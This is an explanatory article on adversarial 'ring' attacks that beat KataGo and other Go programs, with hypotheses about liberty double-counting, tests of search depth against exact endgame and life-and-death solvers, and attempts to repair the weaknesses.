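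These low win rates probably understate how much other programs share the weakness. In *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion of the attack, Wu reports testing Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Minigo on positions with rings, which all three misjudged as badly as KataGo did. Wu attributes the difference in results mainly to the adversary's training against KataGo, and perhaps also to differences in how the programs play, which make rings easier to provoke in some than in others. In the same discussion, Tony Wang points out that a player who won 3.5 per cent of games against the world's top-ranked professional would rank among the world's top 250. The adversary is far weaker than that, so it must have found a specific flaw in ELF OpenGo too.

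### Kellin Pelrine's wins by hand

Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur and the team's Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and then used it without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, the strongest KataGo program then available on KGS, run by someone outside the team. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move.

His method follows the adversary's. He places a small group where the program will surround it, surrounds the program's stones, and then secures the capture before the program defends. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Against KataGo, he had the inner group in place by move 36. By move 95, he had made closing the ring Black's best move. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save any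 of its stones in that area.

So KataGo can form the ring without making a bad move, and its mistake is failing to defend the ring later. If it always avoided rings, it would lose points in positions like this one.

Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones. A professional given nine stones would win practically every game against any opponent. The program's stones surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the start, which made the attack slightly harder to set up. By move 141 he had surrounded this ring of stones, but he left so many gaps that the program could easily have made the group live or captured important white stones. It did neither and resigned at move 227. This was a worse failure than missing one precise defence, since several would have worked.

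Other players have repeated the attack. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports wins by Go enthusiasts against two more programs, Sai and Fine Art. In Jasiek's thread, a member recalled that a player ranked 5 kyu, well below Pelrine, had also reported success. Players at that level can use the attack because it is a general plan rather than an exact sequence of moves.

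### Counting the same liberties twice

Wu noticed in 2020 or 2021 that networks misjudged rings, before anyone had trained an adversary to produce them. He starts his explanation by noting that information in a convolutional network spreads only one point per layer. Such a network could count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. If the total from a stone's eastern neighbour is three and the stone has one liberty of its own, a total of four passes to its western neighbour.

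This way of counting liberties works on a group without a loop, even one with many branches, because the count for each liberty reaches a given stone by only one route. In a ring-shaped group, the totals keep circulating, so the network counts the same liberties again.

Suppose that a ring has 24 stones and eight evenly spread liberties, and that totals move one stone per layer. After k layers, a stone has received the liberties of k stones from each direction and added its own, so its count is

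(2k + 1) × 8 / 24

This gives 8.3 after 12 layers, which is nearly right, but 24.3 after 36 layers, which is three times the true number. On a straight chain of 24 stones, the count stays at eight once the totals from both ends have arrived. If the white stones around the ring have 12 liberties, Black is losing the race by a wide margin, but a network that counts 24 for Black would rate the ring as safe. These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has measured such a count inside KataGo.

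In the Life in 19x19 thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu applies the same idea to eyes. This error could be more harmful, because a group with two eyes lives whatever surrounds it. A network that counts one eye twice can therefore judge the group alive regardless of the surrounding stones.

A network gains little in self-play from learning a better method. To count liberties correctly on a ring, it would have to track which ones it had already counted, which takes more of its capacity. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are extremely common, and a few layers can recognise them as a whole. Wu estimates that large rings that are not clearly safe for some other reason probably occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. Some large rings do live, so even then the wrong count often leads to the right verdict.

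Wu's hypothesis combines two of the possible causes of these failures: the network's design makes the wrong method easier to learn, and training includes too few rings to correct the error. It does not involve a shortage of layers, because the double counting in the example begins only after the totals have had time to travel all the way around the ring.

### Breaking the ring

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from small changes to a position. Wu compared rings with similar groups that did not connect back to themselves. KataGo consistently misjudged the closed rings but judged the open groups correctly, even when the open groups also enclosed enemy stones and the capturing race had the same correct result. It misjudged the rings whether most of their liberties were inside or outside.

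KataGo's ownership prediction made this comparison more precise by showing Wu which stones the network rated as safe, as well as its predicted winner. He added and removed liberties, filled eyes, and made or broke connections. The large error appeared when a connection closed the ring.

This counts against explanations based on distance. If breaking the ring with one stone leaves the rest of the group in place, the eyes and liberties are about as far apart as before and the capture is about as many moves away. A network with too short a range, or a search that stopped too soon, should have similar trouble with both versions. Search depth still affects whether KataGo detects the danger before the decisive move, but it doesn't explain why KataGo misjudges the closed ring to begin with.

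The comparison shows that the ring matters, but it does not show that the network counts anything twice. Jasiek objected in the forum thread that Wu was guessing at the contents of a black box. Wu agreed that his explanation was "not proven", but thought it likely to be right at a high level. Elsewhere he said he was more than 70 per cent confident in the general idea of convolution combined with scarce data, even if the details turned out to be wrong.

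### Two channels in layer 26

Wang and colleagues looked for traces of the error inside KataGo's network. They used three pairs of positions, one built by hand and two taken from or based on real games. In each pair, they broke the ring by changing the colour of one or two stones or by moving one stone a single point. The best move and the life or death of every group stayed the same, and the score changed by at most one point. They ran the network on both positions without search and compared its internal numbers layer by layer.

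The team compared about 40 layers. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed clearly over the whole board, and no earlier layer had a comparable difference. The same channels stood out when the team gave one ring position to two versions of KataGo, one from before its developers began including rings in its training and one from after. As a check, they took a position where the ring was already broken and moved a stone without affecting the ring. Nothing unusual then appeared in those channels.

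These channels are clearly related to rings, but they may contain the result of the mistake rather than its cause. KataGo evaluates the two positions in a pair very differently, so any channel that reflects who is winning should also differ between them, probably across the whole board. Two details fit this reading. The sign of the difference depended on whose turn it was, as it would for a channel that expresses the evaluation from one player's side. The difference was also smaller when the ring was really alive, where the mistake affects the evaluation less.

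The team also doubts that the error begins at layer 26. Training on rings changed the network's internal numbers slightly from about layer 11 and noticeably by around layer 21. If the network adds up liberties step by step, the double counting should build up over many layers before it affects the evaluation.

The team also did not replace the values in these channels to see whether KataGo's judgement changed, as Du did with channel 118 in Leela Zero. If copying in the values from the broken ring made the network evaluate the closed ring as in danger, the channels would be at least part of the process that produces the error. Testing for double counting itself would require a different experiment, comparing rings of different lengths with the same number of liberties. The totals can go round a shorter ring more times in the same number of layers, so Wu's method should overcount more on short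 rings than on long ones, at least until a ring is small enough for the network to recognise as a whole.

A later result complicates the convolution part of the explanation. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a Go program trained with a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can exchange information within one layer, was still vulnerable to the ring attack. Wu had said beforehand that a transformer might or might not be vulnerable. A transformer doesn't need to pass totals from neighbour to neighbour, but it might still learn to count along the stones if that works in nearly all of its training games. The scarcity of rings in training could contribute to the failure in both kinds of network, and KataGo's existing design did improve on many ring positions after training on a small number of them.

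## How far ahead the missed captures lie, and what more search does

Wang and colleagues found that when KataGo makes the fatal mistake that loses a ring, the capture is on average only six to eight moves away, while a ladder can run for 59. This is evidence against the explanation that KataGo loses its rings because the capture lies too many moves ahead. Yet in some of these positions, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

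### Counting from the decisive move

The count starts at the decisive move, KataGo's last chance to win with correct play. It ends when the adversary could capture the ring by the fastest route. The count uses this route rather than the moves played because KataGo might resign first, or the adversary might delay a capture that KataGo could no longer prevent.

Delaying moves, such as a threat elsewhere that the adversary has to answer, complicate the count. The team counted only the delays that KataGo played, because counting every possible delay would include many that didn't affect the search, and counting none would leave out some that may have misled it.

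The sample contained 25 games that KataGo lost at 1,600 visits per move and 25 that it lost at ten million, after one game with an unusually complicated ko fight was replaced. The missed capture lay an average of 6.36 moves ahead at 1,600 visits (standard deviation 2.87) and 8.36 at ten million (standard deviation 2.69). If the extra search had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 70 comparisons (p = 0.014). With so few games, though, the true difference could be anywhere from about half a move to three and a half moves.

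The adversary often spends more than 100 moves preparing its trap, but KataGo doesn't need to foresee the preparation, since one good move at the end of it would still save the ring. But individual captures can take much longer than the average. In one of Kellin Pelrine's wins by hand, the ring came off the board nearly 40 moves after its capture had become unavoidable.

Extra search probably forced the adversary to set deeper traps. Six of the 25 games at 1,600 visits had a distance of only three moves, while none of those at ten million had a distance under five. However, the adversary in the 1,600-visit games was an earlier version that had trained against at most 256 visits, while the final version, which played the ten-million-visit games, had trained against up to 131,072.

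Selection may also have contributed, because the sample contains only games KataGo lost, and KataGo is more likely to win games with shallow traps. Wang and colleagues dismiss this effect as small because the adversary won about three quarters of its games at ten million visits. But if the missing quarter were the games with the shallowest traps, leaving them out could have raised the mean by about 1.2 moves, more than half of the difference. That is an extreme assumption, since the adversary also loses games through its own blunders.

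### More visits on the same positions

To test search directly, the team took ten decisive positions that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and searched them again with more visits. Choosing them required Pelrine's expertise, because the team wanted positions with clear winning and losing moves, and many positions contain moves that only postpone the outcome. The team also tested the six positions in which the capture was only three moves away.

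| Visits | Ten positions: winning move | Ten positions: inconclusive move | Ten positions: losing move | Six three-move traps: winning move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Most of these mistakes were partly due to too little search, since the network stayed the same. But the three-move traps were no easier than the other positions. In one of them, KataGo still chose the wrong move after a million visits and found the right one only at 2.5 million. The shortest traps should have needed the fewest visits if distance were the main difficulty, but six positions are too few to establish a pattern.

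In one of the ten positions, KataGo found a winning move at 50,000 visits, chose an inconclusive one at 100,000 and returned to a winning one at 250,000. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) discusses games in which searching deeper leads to worse decisions. This single lapse is weak evidence of that effect, because two searches of the same position can give different results.

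### Whole games at one million and ten million visits

With a million visits per move, KataGo lost 82 per cent of 50 games to the final adversary. With ten million it lost 72 per cent of 50, though an appendix to the same paper gives 76.7 per cent. The same version of KataGo had lost 97.3 per cent at 4,096 visits, so more search clearly helped. But 50 games are too few to show that ten million visits are better than one million.

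More visits help much more in ordinary play than against the adversary. Wang and colleagues estimate that going from 1,600 visits to 80,000 gave an older KataGo network about 830 Elo points, enough to win 99 games in 100 against itself at the lower setting. Against the adversary, about 2,400 times as many visits raised KataGo's wins from 3 games in 100 to 28. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. To finish the games in reasonable time, the team ran 1,024 search threads in parallel, which makes each visit somewhat less useful.

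KataGo's additional wins also overstate how much its judgment of the rings improved with more search. The adversary's search predicts KataGo's replies from the policy network alone, and these predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. At a million visits, the adversary lost nine of 50 games, but in five of those it had already trapped a ring and then let it escape. When the team had the adversary also simulate KataGo's search, the adversary found the right move in all five positions, in some cases with only ten simulated visits. KataGo had therefore reached a lost position in at least 46 of the 50 games.

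KataGo might also win more often simply because a longer search leads it to form fewer rings. The authors compare this to a person who seldom eats poisonous mushrooms because they dislike all mushrooms, even if they are bad at telling which are poisonous. The tests on fixed positions avoid this problem because the ring is already on the board.

The final adversary's traps were harder than those in the ten positions. The team took five decisive positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits for each. It chose a losing move in all five, so a thousandfold increase in visits can leave the mistake in place. A million visits had already failed in these positions, so they do not show how often a billion would fail in general. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that after KataGo's developers added rings to its training, new adversaries'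 win rates also fell as its visits increased.

The adversary does not win by looking further ahead than KataGo. It used 600 visits per move, about 1/17,000 of the number KataGo used in the largest test. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits did not help in games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

### How a short refutation stays hidden

Suppose Black has a ring in danger but plays elsewhere, and White then needs three attacking moves to capture it. To reject Black's move, KataGo's search has to find all three of White's moves. But a network that rates the ring as safe may give each of them a low prior, because attacking a safe ring achieves little. It may also rate an attack that gains no territory as worse than White's other moves.

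If a move looks worse than its best rival by an amount Δ, the selection rule can give it another visit only when

N_parent > (Δ · (1 + N_move) / (c · P))²

The number of visits to the position must therefore grow with the square of the number of visits to the move. If the refutation contains several such moves, the squaring repeats at each one. The table shows how many visits the search needs before it first tries one, two or three attacking moves in a row, assuming that c is 1.1, each attacking move has a prior of 5 per cent, and Black's replies do not divide the visits further.

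| Attacking moves in succession | Visits needed if they look as good as White's other moves | Visits needed if they look worse by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 25 |
| 2 | 400 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 1.8 million |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published the priors and values along a missed capture. With them, a small error in the evaluation can increase the visits needed far more than a low prior alone. A long ladder can be easier to search than a short sequence of unlikely moves. If each move in a 60-move ladder gets 98 per cent of the visits, 30 per cent of visits reach the end, compared with one in 8,000 for a sequence with three attacking moves at 5 per cent each.

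*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) shows how badly AlphaGo's selection rule can do on an artificial problem with 20 successive decisions. Stopping at any point gives a slightly better reward than stopping one step later, but continuing to the end gives the best reward. The search needs more than 10²⁰⁰ visits to find that reward, while checking every path would take about a million steps. Go positions are not built to be this misleading, but Go has far too many paths for a program to check them all.

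Black's delaying moves make the search harder still, because White must have an answer to every threat. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, studied this effect in simple game trees with two choices at every turn. If the winning side's critical choice lies d moves deep, the losing side can force the search through 2^(d/2) different lines by switching to another line whenever one starts to look bad. They studied an older form of tree search without a policy network. A policy network's priors reduce the number of lines that a program like KataGo searches, but a player with a large ring on the board usually has more than two possible replies.

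The adversary's style may create these delays. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website about a retrained KataGo, notes that long groups near the edge give KataGo a series of moves that still gain points, and suggests that these may misdirect its search. If a line of search follows such moves and ends before the capture, the value network still rates the ring as safe. This is a form of the horizon effect.

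### One network judges every position

KataGo's search uses the same network to suggest moves and to judge the resulting positions, as Wu points out in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. If the network wrongly rates Black's ring as safe, the search gives White's correct attack few visits, and those visits usually still return a high value for Black until the capture is very close.

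After the search finds the capture, it still has to overcome the earlier evaluations. If n visits have given a move an average value of v, and every later visit returns 1, the number of later visits needed to raise the average to t is

n · (t − v) / (1 − t)

Ramanujan and co-authors use this formula to show why a search that averages is slow to correct early mistakes. If KataGo has made 100,000 visits to Black's move elsewhere, and they give White an average winning chance of 0.01, White's average reaches 0.5 only after another 98,000 visits that all end in the capture.

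KataGo can reject the move before then if an alternative looks better, but most of the alternatives have the same flaw. Dozens of other moves also fail to save the ring, and the network may rate Black as winning after each of them. Finding the capture after one of these moves doesn't change the network's output after the others, so the search may have to refute them separately. The move that saves the ring stands out only after the search has lowered its estimates for the others. If there are 30 such moves and the search needs 8,000 visits to first reach the capture after each, that alone takes 240,000 visits.

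Ramanujan and colleagues measured a similar delay in artificial trees where the wrong first move looked better on average than the right one. They kept the winning plan after the right move short and varied the depth of the wrong move's refutation. When early samples also favoured the wrong move, the search needed 148 visits to settle on the winning move if the refutation was shallow and 3,800 if it was deep. The right move was equally simple in both cases, so the search used the extra visits to find the refutation.

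Search corrects the network much faster when the search soon reaches a result that does not depend on the network's judgement. The adversary that tricked KataGo into passing too early won all 160 games when KataGo played without search, but only 15 per cent when KataGo had eight visits. Even when that adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly, it won only 8 per cent at 16 visits. If KataGo passes, the adversary's pass in reply ends the game, so a single visit to that reply gives the exact result and exposes the mistake.

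Search can also correct a confident error in a harder problem. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* describes a problem in which Black can live by letting White capture several stones and then capturing White's stones in return. The network rated one position in this problem at 0.99 for White, on a scale from −1 to 1, but the solver's tree search gradually corrected the values and solved the problem. The solver only had to determine whether one group lived, whereas KataGo has to choose among moves all over the board.

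In *beyond the board exploring ai robustness through go*, a discussion of later attacks on KataGo, the commenter gwern suggested that they looked like a "horizon blindspot", in which the collapse lies too many steps ahead for the network and the tree search never finds it. Wu replied that one of the attacks, which depends on an unusual case of the rule against repeating positions, involves no horizon effect. He said that the policy and value are both wrong about something two or three moves away, and that search fixes this error more easily than it fixes rings because it is so close. For rings, he again blamed their rarity in self-play. On this view, the problem starts with the network's error, and distance affects how many visits search needs to correct it.

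## Tests on positions whose correct result is known

The adversary was trained to reach positions that KataGo misjudges, so its games show how badly KataGo can err but not how often it errs in other positions. A fairer test needs positions chosen without regard to whether KataGo misjudges them, and correct answers that do not come from another fallible program.

Match results don't identify which moves were mistakes. Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, note that both colours win some games when a program plays itself. Under perfect play with no draws, the same colour would win every time, so the program must be making mistakes. A program's reputation can also be misleading. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, recall that after researchers solved the board game awari in 2002, two top programs that people had thought almost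 perfect turned out to have chosen a correct move in only 82 and 87 per cent of cases.

Nobody can solve Go on a full board. In *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, Kharma and Schintke (2026) give results for empty boards of up to 30 points and estimate that a 6-by-6 board would take their 192-thread machine about 50 days. The correct result can also depend on details of the rules. On a 4-by-7 board, Black wins by 28 points under a simple ko rule but by 12 if players may never repeat an earlier position. Tests of stronger programs therefore use special positions, in which a simple strategy wins or the board divides into parts that a solver can handle.

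### A board that Black wins by reconnecting

Wang and colleagues built one such board by hand. Black's stones are in separate columns, with two empty points between neighbouring groups. If White plays on one of these points, Black plays on the other and connects the groups. If White plays elsewhere, Black connects any two groups that are still separate. Once all the columns are connected, they surround a large white group on the right, which Black captures to win.

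A person can follow this rule without reading ahead, yet KataGo loses 40 per cent of games as Black when it plays itself from this position. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo struggles because it must carry out the strategy flawlessly over many moves, since one missed reply lets White cut the groups apart.

Small error rates do add up quickly in such a task. If Black must answer n threats and fails to answer each with probability e, independently, it loses with probability

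1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With 25 threats, an error rate of 2 per cent per threat is enough to lose 40 per cent of games. With 10 threats the rate would have to be 5 per cent, and with 50 it would have to be 1 per cent. These rates are illustrative, because the number of threats in KataGo's games is unpublished. KataGo also plays White and may miss its chance to cut, in which case Black's error rate would have to be higher.

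This is a different kind of long range from a ladder. Black never has to look far ahead to see the cut, because White can make it on the next move. The capture that makes the cut matter comes much later, but even a shallow search would find each reply if the value network evaluated the danger correctly.

The errors may not be independent. If KataGo misunderstood the whole position in 40 per cent of games and played perfectly in the rest, the result would be the same. Testing boards with fewer threats could help to separate the two explanations. If the errors are independent and occur at a rate of 2 per cent per threat, cutting the number of threats from 25 to 12 should reduce Black's losses to about 22 per cent. Wang and colleagues report no such comparison. They acknowledge that the board looks unlike a real game, so a lack of similar positions in training could also explain the mistakes.

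### KataGo against an exact endgame solver

Husna and Müller, at the University of Alberta, tested KataGo on endgames in which most of the board already belongs securely to one side. The small fights that remain don't affect one another, so an exact solution is possible.

The solver first identifies the stones and territory that are certainly safe, then divides the rest of the board into separate fights. In each fight it searches every local sequence, including those in which one player moves twice in a row, since the opponent may have played elsewhere in between. From the results it calculates each move's incentive, which is how much the move improves its player's position. If one move has a better incentive than all the others, it is optimal and the solver needs no further search. Otherwise, the solver runs a minimax search over the best candidates. The method can handle solutions of more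 than 60 moves.

Dividing the board into separate fights greatly reduces the solver's work. Players can order the moves of ten separate two-move fights in more than two quadrillion ways, although many of these lead to the same position. The solver examines the ten fights one at a time, whereas KataGo searches and evaluates the whole board.

The test began with 22 problems from *Mathematical Go*, a 1994 book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. According to *Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024), the thesis behind the study, Berlekamp beat a Japanese champion from an endgame of this kind, then swapped sides and won again.

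The researchers also used modified versions of the 22 problems, with the fights separated more clearly for the solver. They collected 126 more positions by having the solver play out nine of the modified problems, and another 371 from simplified versions of a 19-by-19 problem with 29 fights. They tested a strong KataGo network with 18 blocks and a weak one with six. The table gives the share of positions in which KataGo chose a wrong move, averaged over five runs.

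| Positions | Weak network, no search | Weak network, 100 visits | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 60% | 56% | 42% | 26% |
| 22 modified problems | 65% | 59% | 38% | 23% |
| 126 from the solver's games | 22% | 16% | 6% | 2% |
| 371 from the simplified problem | 4% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The differences between the rows largely reflect how hard the positions are. Most of the original problems have only one or two winning moves, while positions in the last two rows often have four to ten. None of these figures is an error rate for ordinary games, because Berlekamp and Wolfe composed their problems to be difficult and to have results decided by half a point.

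KataGo also played against the solver from 120 positions taken from the solver's games. It took White, the winning side, and lost 11 times, or 9 per cent. Husna gives KataGo's search as 100 visits per move, though the later paper says 500. The loss rate is compatible with an error rate of 2 per cent per position, since errors at that rate over six moves would lose about 11 per cent of games. But the 120 positions come from only nine problems, so a single recurring mistake could account for several of the losses.

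Many of the mistakes involved long corridors, narrow open areas that the players can push into from one end. The network has not learned the exact relative values of moves there and often ranks a simple capture above a move worth slightly more. In one modified problem, only D7 wins, but the strong network gave E1 a prior 49 percentage points higher than D7's. Unlike the misjudged rings, these positions require comparing small gains precisely, and no large group is in danger.

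KataGo also had trouble with relative values in positions where it kept the win. In positions from the simplified problem in which one incentive was best, the strong network with 100 visits always chose a winning move, but it chose a move with the best incentive only 74 per cent of the time. Its other choices weren't mistakes if the aim is only to win.

### When a longer search chose a worse move

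Husna and Müller doubled the search ten times, from 100 to 102,400 visits. The weak network improved steadily but still solved only about 60 per cent of the original and modified problems. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. With 22 problems in a set, one changed answer moves the success rate by 4.5 percentage points, so the decline may involve only a few positions.

One of these positions is the modified version of problem C.11 with 29 fights. Four moves win, including P9. KataGo first chose losing moves, began to choose P9 after 1,600 visits, and with more search switched to C5, which loses. It gave both winning and losing moves a high chance of success throughout. When the true difference is half a point and the estimates for the moves are nearly equal, small errors can determine which move the search selects.

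More search did not help KataGo solve problem C.3. The only winning move is K1, to which the network gave a prior of 10 per cent, compared with 35, 17 and 11 per cent for three losing moves. KataGo's choice switched among those three in searches of up to 200,000 visits. After 25,600 visits, nearly all further visits went to a losing move, F11. Haque and colleagues report that KataGo put White's chance of winning at 30 to 34 per cent, although White wins with perfect play.

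The prior was low but not tiny, and K1 received enough visits for its estimated value to rise and then fall again, so the prior can't be the whole explanation. The value network also did not evaluate the positions that followed as wins. To correct this error, the search would have had to play out many small fights in the right order. The solver avoids this by treating the fights separately.

Distance from the final result probably contributed to the errors, but the study did not measure it directly. The closest measure is the number of unsettled points. With 100 visits, the strong network made no mistakes in small endgames and only a few in large ones. The weak network without search failed even with three points left, so errors can occur even when the result is near.

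Chess allows a more direct measure, because complete databases of endgames with few pieces give the number of moves to checkmate. Haque and colleagues compared Leela Chess Zero's errors with "decision depth", roughly how far away the checkmate is. Without search, the network made some blunders at very low depths. Even a small search removed every error below a depth of 35, which is good evidence that distance limited the search in those endgames.

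### Proofs that a group can live

A different kind of solver can prove the answer to a life-and-death problem, in which one player tries to save a group and the other tries to kill it. The proof is difficult because it must account for every move, and the attacker can play anywhere on the board.

The solver looks for positions in which the group is unconditionally alive, meaning the attacker couldn't capture it even with unlimited moves in a row. It then marks the area this result depends on, called the relevance zone. *A Local-Pattern Related Look-Up Table* (2022) defines this zone so that any position with the same stones inside it and the same player to move is also a win for the defender, regardless of the stones outside it.

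The proof works backwards from these positions. The solver needs only one winning move on the defender's turn, but it has to answer every move on the attacker's turn. A reply that defeats one move outside the zone also defeats all the others outside it, so only moves inside the zone need separate answers. The solver combines the zones from all these lines into a larger one. In an example from *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games* (2021), the attacker has only two points left to try, E2 and F2.

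*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* reports on 106 problems from a book by the professional Cho Chikun. An earlier method, which needed a person to mark the area to search, solved 11 of them. Relevance zones raised this to 68, and storing patterns for reuse raised it to 83, with five minutes per problem.

The study describes misjudgements by the solver's own network and did not test KataGo. The network had five blocks and learned to make groups live as quickly as possible. Several of the misjudgements involved ishinoshita, in which a player gives up stones and then captures opposing stones in the space they leave.

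In one such problem, White has to sacrifice three stones in the corner. The network gave the correct first move a prior of 11 per cent, its second-highest, but then rated the resulting position at 0.99 for Black on a scale from −1 to 1. The search eventually moved this estimate to −0.95. In the main line White is certain to live after seven moves, so the network was almost completely wrong about a result that was not many moves away.

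The study suggests that ishinoshita was too rare in the training data. This is plausible, but the researchers did not retrain the network on more examples, and a network this small might have had trouble anyway. In another problem, the network's values were wrong for the first two moves and became correct after the third. This is consistent with a limit on how far ahead the network could judge, although each move also leaves it fewer possibilities to consider.

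The solver also found valid answers that the book does not list as correct. In one problem, its move saves the group but leaves less territory, which the book classifies as a failure. In another, its first move works but is missing from the book. A test that relies on published answers can therefore mark a correct move as wrong.

*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested KataGo on life-and-death problems as a comparison for language models. Experts and a Go engine checked the answers, but nobody proved them. Given four first moves to choose from and 200 visits, KataGo was right in 97 per cent of easy problems (whose reference solutions averaged 2.8 moves), 75 per cent of medium ones (6.6 moves) and 58 per cent of hard ones (11.9 moves).

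Errors were more common on problems with longer solutions, but the harder problems also had more plausible wrong moves. When KataGo could play anywhere on the board, its success rate was 49 per cent even on the easy problems, which suit near-beginners. It is unlikely to have misread half of them. Because KataGo plays to win the whole game, it may have chosen a larger move elsewhere over saving or killing a small group.

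### Problem 120 of Igo Hatsuyoron

Some positions are too complex for any of these methods. Many players consider problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a collection compiled by the Japanese master Inoue Dosetsu Inseki in 1713, the hardest Go problem ever composed. Races between huge groups fill the whole board, and early choices can have effects up to 100 moves later.

According to Jane Street, earlier programs failed almost completely on the problem, and so did KataGo at first. In 2019, Wu trained it for a week on 28 graphics processors, starting about 70 per cent of its self-play games from positions in the problem. KataGo then found most of the surprising moves that people had discovered, including one that it settled on only in the last few days of training. The best human analysis had Black winning by three points, but KataGo's new moves led to a win for White by one or two. In some lines,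 its estimates were still far off, or it needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on the right move.

Three amateurs continued the work. Their website, Igo Hatsuyôron 120, reports that the problem was "potentially" solved in February 2022, after 11 months of training KataGo. The main line has 205 moves, and White wins by one point. KataGo found it in less than four months and did not change it in the next seven, even when the amateurs tried to make it explore more. This is somewhat reassuring, but the line would also have stayed the same if KataGo had never tried the move that refutes it, and the amateurs warn that a crucial move may still be missing. They give the same warning about newer lines on the site, which come from games that two specially trained networks played in 2023 and 2024.

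Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *Black's Missing 71st Stone* (2022) describes a weakness that appeared when Thomas Redecker, one of the amateurs, removed a black stone from the upper right of the problem. When KataGo played from the start, White answered an early black push there with its usual move, which loses a point according to the amateurs' analysis. When play began 76 moves later, KataGo answered the push correctly.

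Redecker's explanation is that the consequences were at first beyond KataGo's "event horizon". But Black pushed at different stages of the two games, and the correct replies differed, so KataGo did not face the same decision twice. Its training had covered only the original problem, and Redecker also suggests that it may have played as usual in a position it had never seen.

Redecker could detect mistakes even without a known answer by changing the points bonus and letting KataGo play both sides from the start. When White gave Black one point, White won by one. When White gave only half a point, which should have been easier for White, Black won by one and a half. At least one of the two games contained a mistake that changed the result. If White can force a finish at least one point ahead on the board, White should have won the second game, and if not, Black should not have lost the first.

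## Attempts to repair the failures

After a week of training on positions from problem 120, KataGo found most of the moves that people had discovered. Wu knew in advance which problem he wanted KataGo to solve, but ladders and rings are harder to repair because the program has to judge them correctly in new games. KataGo's developers and outside researchers have given the network exact answers as input, trained it on known mistakes, trained it against a series of adversaries and tried other network designs. These repairs prevented many errors, but every new adversary that researchers trained against a repaired program found a way to beat it.

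### Exact answers as input

KataGo runs a conventional ladder search before its network evaluates a position, as the first AlphaGo did. The results fill four of the 18 board grids that the network takes as input. Three mark stones that the other side can capture in a ladder, in the current position and one and two turns earlier. The fourth marks moves that would catch the opponent's stones in a ladder.

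The liberty grids only count up to three liberties. Other grids mark moves that the ko rules forbid and areas that are unconditionally safe. None of these grids shows whether a large ring with more than three liberties will live. Most groups that survive are not unconditionally safe until late in the game, if ever, so a missing mark is weak evidence that a group will die.

Wu measured the combined value of these inputs in training runs of about two days. The full program reached a rating of 1,329 Elo on the scale used for these runs. Without the game-specific inputs, it reached 1,168 and needed about 1.55 times as much training as the full program to reach that rating. The reduced version also lacked two minor shortcuts for ending games, and Wu did not test the ladder grids separately.

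### Information from the whole board

Wu's other early change was to the network itself. In Go Magic's interview, he explains that AlphaZero's network had no component that could take in the whole board at once, although a local decision in Go may depend on a ko in the opposite corner. KataGo therefore uses global pooling in two or three of its blocks. A pooling layer takes some of the block's channels and reduces each grid to three numbers: its average, its average scaled by the width of the board, and its maximum. Learned weights combine these numbers into a single adjustment, b, for each of the block's other channels. The network adds it at every point:

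new value at point i = old value at point i + b

Because b is the same everywhere, it can carry a fact such as "Black has a ko threat somewhere" or "White is ahead" to every part of the board in one step. It is much less suited to counting one group's liberties, because an average over the board mixes that group with all the others. Removing global pooling lowered the rating after two days to 1,153, a slightly larger drop than removing the game-specific inputs caused. But KataGo already had global pooling when the original adversary beat it, so access to whole-board information did not prevent the ring error.

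### A ladder KataGo misread in 2021

The ladder grids cover only chases in which the defender keeps running. A defender can also pause to make a threat elsewhere, and if the attacker answers it, the new stone may break the ladder. Until that stone is on the board, the grids still mark the running stones as capturable, so KataGo's main search has to find the threat.

sunshower (2021), in *KataGo Ladder Blindness*, posted a position from a match between KataGo and Leela Zero in which something like this went wrong. KataGo, playing Black, chose a move that depended on a ladder several moves later. The ladder did not work, and the move lost the game. KataGo's highest-rated 40-block network at the time still recommended it after more than 500,000 visits. Wu replied that the program was misreading a deep tactic for breaking the ladder, which he called "not exactly a blind spot, just some misreading".

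sunshower had found the position about six months earlier and had waited to see whether further self-play would correct the mistake. It did not. The final network from KataGo's previous training run had no trouble with the same ladder, so sunshower asked whether continued training could introduce new blind spots. In this position it apparently did, but one example cannot show how often that happens.

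### Starting games from known failures

Wu said he would see whether sunshower's position could be useful in training. KataGo starts a small share of its self-play games from chosen positions instead of an empty board. The program plays on from there as usual and learns from its search and the result, so nobody has to supply the correct moves.

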